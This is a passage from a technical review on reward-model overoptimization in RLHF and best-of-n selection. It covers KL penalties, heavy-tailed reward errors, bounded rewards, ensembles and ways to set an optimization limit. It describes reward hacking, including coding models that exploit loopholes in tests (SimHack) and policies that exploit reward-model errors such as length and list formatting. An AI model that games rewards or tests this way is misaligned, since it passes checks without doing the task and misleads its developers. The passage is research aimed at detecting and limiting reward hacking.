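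Errors in locating the peaks raise these figures further. If repeating the whole measurement gave peaks that had a correlation of 0.67 with the original ones, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only √0.67, or 0.82, with the measured peaks. The true correlation would then have to be 0.67 for the observed one to average 0.55. More prompts would reduce these errors, but only more reward models would lower the 0.41 threshold, to about 0.28 with 50 models.

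### Confirmation with reinforcement learning

A predictor that works for best-of-n may fail for reinforcement learning, which is also much noisier. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained coding models in 325 runs and recorded the step at which at least half of the responses exploited a loophole in the tests. This onset differs from a peak in gold reward, but it shows how much onset can vary between runs. They ran each of eight training recipes ten times. The median onset in five of a recipe's runs predicted the median in the other five with an error of 24%, and the rank correlation across recipes was only 0.67.

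Deng and colleagues did better with a simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model. It tracks only how often each prompt leads to a correct, exploitative or other response, and how those frequencies change with training. Its error was 11% and its rank correlation was 0.85, about as high as noise of that size allows. So a predictor can work well without access to hidden states, at least where software can detect the exploit. They also found that onset depended on the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of responses per prompt. A reward model's linear range doesn't reflect any of these, so a test of whether it predicts onset has to hold them constant.

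A reasonable confirmation would use the six reward models trained on 80,000 comparisons, with five reinforcement learning runs for each and no KL penalty. Before training, the team would predict which three will peak earliest. If linear range had no bearing on the peak, this prediction would be right by chance one time in 20. Each run should continue well past the peak, and the team should average the gold curves of repeated runs at equal KL divergence, because runs reach the same KL divergence at different steps. The team could also record hidden-state distance and the outlier share that Miao and colleagues used, which would take little extra work and show whether either one gives an earlier warning.

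### Results that would refute the claim

The thresholds here are conventions, but the team should fix them before seeing any gold scores. Any of these results would count against the claim:

- **Little or no correlation.** An observed correlation of 0.1 or less would rule out a true one of 0.5 or more, at the usual 95% confidence. It would leave open a correlation of 0.3, which would be too weak to set a training limit with.
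- **A clear negative correlation.** Linear range might still be a useful predictor, but overoptimization would not begin because responses leave the linear range.
- **The right order but the wrong place.** The claim fails if, for most reward models, responses at the peak have moved less than half the linear range or more than twice as far. A factor of 2 in distance is roughly a factor of 4 in KL divergence, which is more than the flatness of a best-of-n peak can explain.
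- **No improvement on simple predictors.** If data size, validation loss and ensemble disagreement predict the peak just as well without linear range, developers have no reason to measure it.
- **Opposite signs for the two methods.** If a longer linear range goes with a later peak under best-of-n but an earlier one under reinforcement learning, developers could not use cheap best-of-n experiments to decide when to stop training.

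## Setting a limit on optimization

Reinforcement learning stops after a finite number of steps, and best-of-n can't exceed a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n nats from the reference policy. So optimization is unlimited only in the sense that the objective doesn't determine where to stop. Developers can add a limit by restricting distance from the reference policy, the strength of selection, the size of the reward, or reliance on any one reward model.

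### What a KL penalty restricts

A KL penalty is a price. Penalized training has nothing more to gain once another nat of KL divergence would add less than λ to the average reward. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation s, the earlier results for exponential tilting put that point at

KL = s² / (2λ²).

So λ alone doesn't determine how much optimization is applied. If the spread of scores doubles, the same λ allows four times the KL divergence. Bradley–Terry training keeps widening the score gaps between preferred and rejected responses, so a λ that suits one reward model may be much too weak for another that trained longer on the same data.

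The penalty is often too weak to matter. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a default λ of 0.005. With s = 1, the formula puts the optimum at 20,000 nats. No ordinary run would approach that, so the limit is the length of the run. Other recipes, such as *DAPO*, which rewards answers that software can check, have no penalty.

Gao and colleagues compare the KL penalty to early stopping because, with the penalty, gold reward leveled off sooner but was no higher at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, which indirectly slows the growth of KL divergence. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though Gao and colleagues did not know why.

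Later results are consistent with early stopping. When Fu and colleagues raised λ from 0.01 to 0.1, proxy reward fell and the policy won more comparisons. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a λ of 0.2 eliminated the decline in gold reward for single reward models, but final gold reward was substantially lower than with a weaker penalty and an ensemble, so a penalty that prevents the decline can also prevent much of the improvement.

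Reinforcement learning also uses its KL budget inefficiently. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the exact optimum of penalized training raises average reward by

λ · [KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)],

whatever the distribution of scores. For the tilted policy, log(π/π₀) equals r/λ minus a constant. Averaging this under each policy and subtracting gives the result. They estimated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to this limit everywhere, but reaching its upper end took an n of almost 10,000. PPO, DPO and GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to each prompt, fell well short. A cap on KL divergence therefore limits how far a policy moves, but two policies at the cap can have very different rewards.

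### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL limit works only if very high scores are rare enough under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve any average score, however high, with a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as you like.

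The proof moves a probability of c/t onto scores above t. Those scores average more than t, so the overall average rises by about c or more. The cost is at most about

(c/t) · log(1 / P(score > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose the probability of a score above x is x⁻³ for x above 1. The standard deviation is 0.87, and one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time gains 15 points on average, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original policy. A policy that produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses also gains 15 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. No value of λ prevents this. If the high scores are errors and true reward is light-tailed, true reward stays close to its starting value because the policy has barely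 changed.

Real reward models have a maximum score because text length is limited. The theorem still matters if scores look heavy-tailed over the range a policy can reach, so the team examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normal, but its scores for random token strings were harder to classify.

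The team also searched directly for strings that the larger model scored highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. If scores were normally distributed, the same KL divergence could raise the average by 5 standard deviations. A stronger search might find worse cases, but these results suggest that heavy tails aren't the usual cause of overoptimization.

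Light tails aren't enough for safety, however. The paper proves that weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit if true reward is unbounded and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. Real errors are probably not independent. In one of the paper's examples, true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within 1 point of average quality, and is zero for all others. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then picks only responses from the middle group, so true reward never gets past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but responses near the top of the group have a growing advantage, so it is 1.)

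### Finding the best n

For best-of-n, developers can calculate the limit if they have some gold scores. If g(u) is again the average gold reward of responses at percentile u by proxy reward, best-of-n earns an average gold reward of

G(n) = ∫₀¹ g(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives Khalaf and colleagues' condition for the peak, described earlier.

Suppose g(u) = u − ½u⁵⁰. Quality then rises up to about the 94th percentile and falls to 0.5 at the very top. The integral can be done exactly:

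G(n) = n/(n+1) − ½ · n/(n+50).

The slope of gold reward with respect to n is 1/(n+1)² − 25/(n+50)², which is zero when n + 50 = 5(n + 1), or n = 11.25. Gold reward rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.83 at n = 11, then falls to 0.66 at n = 100. An error confined to the top few percent of responses is enough to make best-of-11 better than best-of-100.

Khalaf and colleagues turned the condition into an algorithm, HedgeTune. It takes a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for n numerically. This works if gold reward has a single peak in n, which is guaranteed if g rises and then falls. If g is more irregular, gold reward could have several peaks, so it's safer to plot the whole curve of gold reward against n.

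HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks one of n responses with probability proportional to exp(percentile/λ). A very small λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large λ picks a response uniformly at random. At the best λ, gold reward and percentile are uncorrelated among the selected responses, so a slightly stronger or weaker preference for high percentiles would not help.

In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the team made the proxy wrong only for the top 5%. With a well-chosen λ, soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on labels from a larger one and used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where gold reward peaked and then fell, an ordinary search over settings found settings that avoided the fall. Where the proxy always conflicted with gold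 reward, the best setting reproduced the reference policy.

Soft selection helped less in robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a faulty simulator to choose among 75 candidate actions. When the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, soft selection raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0%. When the simulator had objects in the wrong positions, the share rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. They also tried discarding every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The number of unsafe choices that passed this filter still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because a larger pool contains more actions that wrongly look safe.

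### Bounding the reward

A bounded reward limits how much a policy can gain from an extreme score. Fu and colleagues replace the score r with

σ(r − r_ref),

where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The result is the reward model's own estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new response. It is steepest at the start of training, when the two scores are similar, and flattens as the lead grows.

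If two responses have leads of 5 and 10, their transformed rewards differ by 0.0066. At λ = 0.005, exponential tilting multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by 3.8, compared with e¹⁰⁰⁰ for the raw scores. Comparisons barely constrain leads this large, so the transform removes the incentive to increase the lead where the data least support it. It also removes the heavy-tail problem, because the average of a reward between 0 and 1 can rise by at most √(KL/2), so a tiny KL divergence can no longer produce a large gain.

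The transform only loosely limits optimization, though. The penalized optimum can have a KL divergence of up to 1/λ, which is 200 nats here. Errors that raise a response's lead from 0 to 2 are as exploitable as before. The transform doesn't affect best-of-n, because it doesn't change which response to a prompt scores highest.

Fu and colleagues compared the transform with seven alternatives, using PPO and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table shows each policy's length-adjusted win rate against the reference policy after one pass through the training data. Another language model judged the comparisons.

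| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log of the logistic function, centered on a high reference score | 47.6% |
| Score from a reward model with averaged weights | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Logistic function of the lead | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its ceiling depended on a running mean, which rose with the policy's scores, so the policy could always get more reward. A fixed ceiling did help, and a lower one helped more.

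The transform mainly preserves gains and has little effect on the best checkpoint's win rate. Part of its benefit probably comes from more stable training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards are harder to predict. In one run with raw scores, the proxy reward collapsed, which does not happen in ordinary overoptimization. The transform also made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic, and with a Qwen model that did not collapse on raw scores.

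Saturation in the transformed reward gives developers a practical signal for when to stop optimizing. In these experiments, the policy still had a high win rate when that reward leveled off. But the transformation is designed to saturate, and where it does so depends on the reward model's leads, so the signal would come too late if quality started to fall at a lead of 1.

### Ensembles and uncertainty

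An ensemble limits reliance on the errors of any one reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five copies of a reward model on the same comparisons with different random seeds. It scored responses by either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a multiple of their variance. With best-of-n, gold reward did not decline under either method up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. It did decline under the plain average when labels were noisy. With PPO, the same two methods reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01) to eliminate it.

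Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and made five reward models from each. At a given size, the 25 reward models had almost the same held-out accuracy, but two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time.

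Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs did best. In best-of-n summarization with the largest reward models, responses chosen by a single model beat the reference policy's in 85.3% of comparisons. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five runs. Under reinforcement learning, response quality still fell in some cases.

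The reason is that the ensemble's members shared some errors. In conversation data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that far from the training data all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

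A simple formula shows how much averaging can achieve. If each of k reward models has error variance v and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the average has error variance

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and infinitely many reduce it by only 50%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the ensemble size k grows, the policy's gold reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all such reward models, with the difference shrinking as 1/√k. A larger ensemble therefore does not correct errors in that average.

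Some newer methods build uncertainty into a single reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) represent a response by a set of factors and give each factor a weight, treating both as random and non-negative. Training favors factors and weights close to zero, so the score should depend on a few useful features. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way on 40,000 comparisons ranked 74.2% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 69.9% for an ensemble. On test pairs where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary reward model.

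Duan and colleagues also report that gold reward kept rising under best-of-n with their reward model where it declined with an ordinary one. Human judges preferred the policy trained with the new method to its starting model in 51% of comparisons and the starting model in 31%, though they judged only 50 pairs. The new reward model takes less compute than an ensemble and reduces known biases such as length. It still learns from the same preference data as an ordinary reward model, so it has no information about responses unlike any in that data.

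### Refreshing the reward model

New comparisons of the current policy's responses do supply that information. When k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, cover a total distance d, the reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues predicts an extra gold reward of β·d·log k. Each round adds (d/k)·(α − β log(d/k)), provided that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. With α/β = 2.5, gold reward in a single round peaks at 20 nats, and four rounds over the same distance would give 2.4 times as much.

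The prediction can't hold for large k, because it implies that ever shorter rounds would give unlimited reward. It does so because the formula's slope is infinite at zero. The best-of-n formula has a finite slope there, and summing it over k rounds gives an extra βd²(1 − 1/k), which never exceeds βd². At the single-round peak, four rounds would then add 75% instead of about 140%. Under either formula, refreshing reduces only the losses in the β term. If noise makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward from the start, the same will happen in every round.

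### Choosing a limit with few gold labels

A developer who can afford only about 2,000 human comparisons can still set a reasonable limit by choosing the right responses to compare. The numbers below are invented, but the calculation is the same for real ones.

1. Sample 2,000 responses to each of 200 prompts from the reference policy, and rank the responses to each prompt by proxy reward.
2. Divide each ranking into five bands, and pick two responses at random from each band. That makes 400 responses per band, 2,000 in all. With plain sampling, only about two of the 2,000 would come from the top 0.1%.
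3. Ask people to compare each one with a random response to the same prompt, and record how often each band wins.

| Band, by proxy reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Bottom 50% | 38% |
| 50% to 90% | 60% |
| 90% to 99% | 71% |
| 99% to 99.9% | 74% |
| Top 0.1% | 60% |

4. Calculate the win rate for each n. The best of n responses falls between percentiles a and b with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, so multiply each band's win rate by this probability and add up the results.

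| n | KL (nats) | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 67.3% |
| 30 | 2.43 | 70.9% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 71.6% |
| 300 | 4.71 | 70.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 65.1% |

5. Choose the smallest n whose win rate is within one standard error of the best. The difference between n = 30 and n = 100 is 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1 point. The limit is therefore n = 30, or 2.4 nats. The higher dose would bring more risk and no improvement that these labels can detect.

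The limit should be transferred to reinforcement learning by matching proxy reward rather than KL divergence, because best-of-n and reinforcement learning use KL divergence so differently. Best-of-30 raises proxy reward by about 2.0 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed, and the exact gain can be calculated from the pool. Training should stop at the first checkpoint that reaches that gain, even if the checkpoint's KL divergence is far above 2.4 nats.

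The pool also helps in choosing λ. Following Monteiro Paes and colleagues, give each response the weight

W = exp(r/λ) / (average of exp(r/λ) for that prompt).

The average of W·log W is the KL divergence of the exact optimum. The predicted overall win rate is the sum of each band's win rate multiplied by its share of the total weight. For normal scores, a gain of 2 standard deviations needs a λ of about s/2, which makes 2,000 responses equivalent to about 37 equally weighted ones. At a gain of 3 standard deviations, they are equivalent to less than one, so the prediction is useless without a much larger pool.

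Reinforcement learning can find responses that the pool doesn't contain, so the developer should reserve another 400 comparisons to test the chosen checkpoint against the reference policy. The measured win rate will have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. If the checkpoint wins 60% of the comparisons instead of the predicted 71%, the policy has probably found errors in the reward model that best-of-n missed. The developer should then test an earlier checkpoint, or use the new comparisons to start refreshing the reward model.
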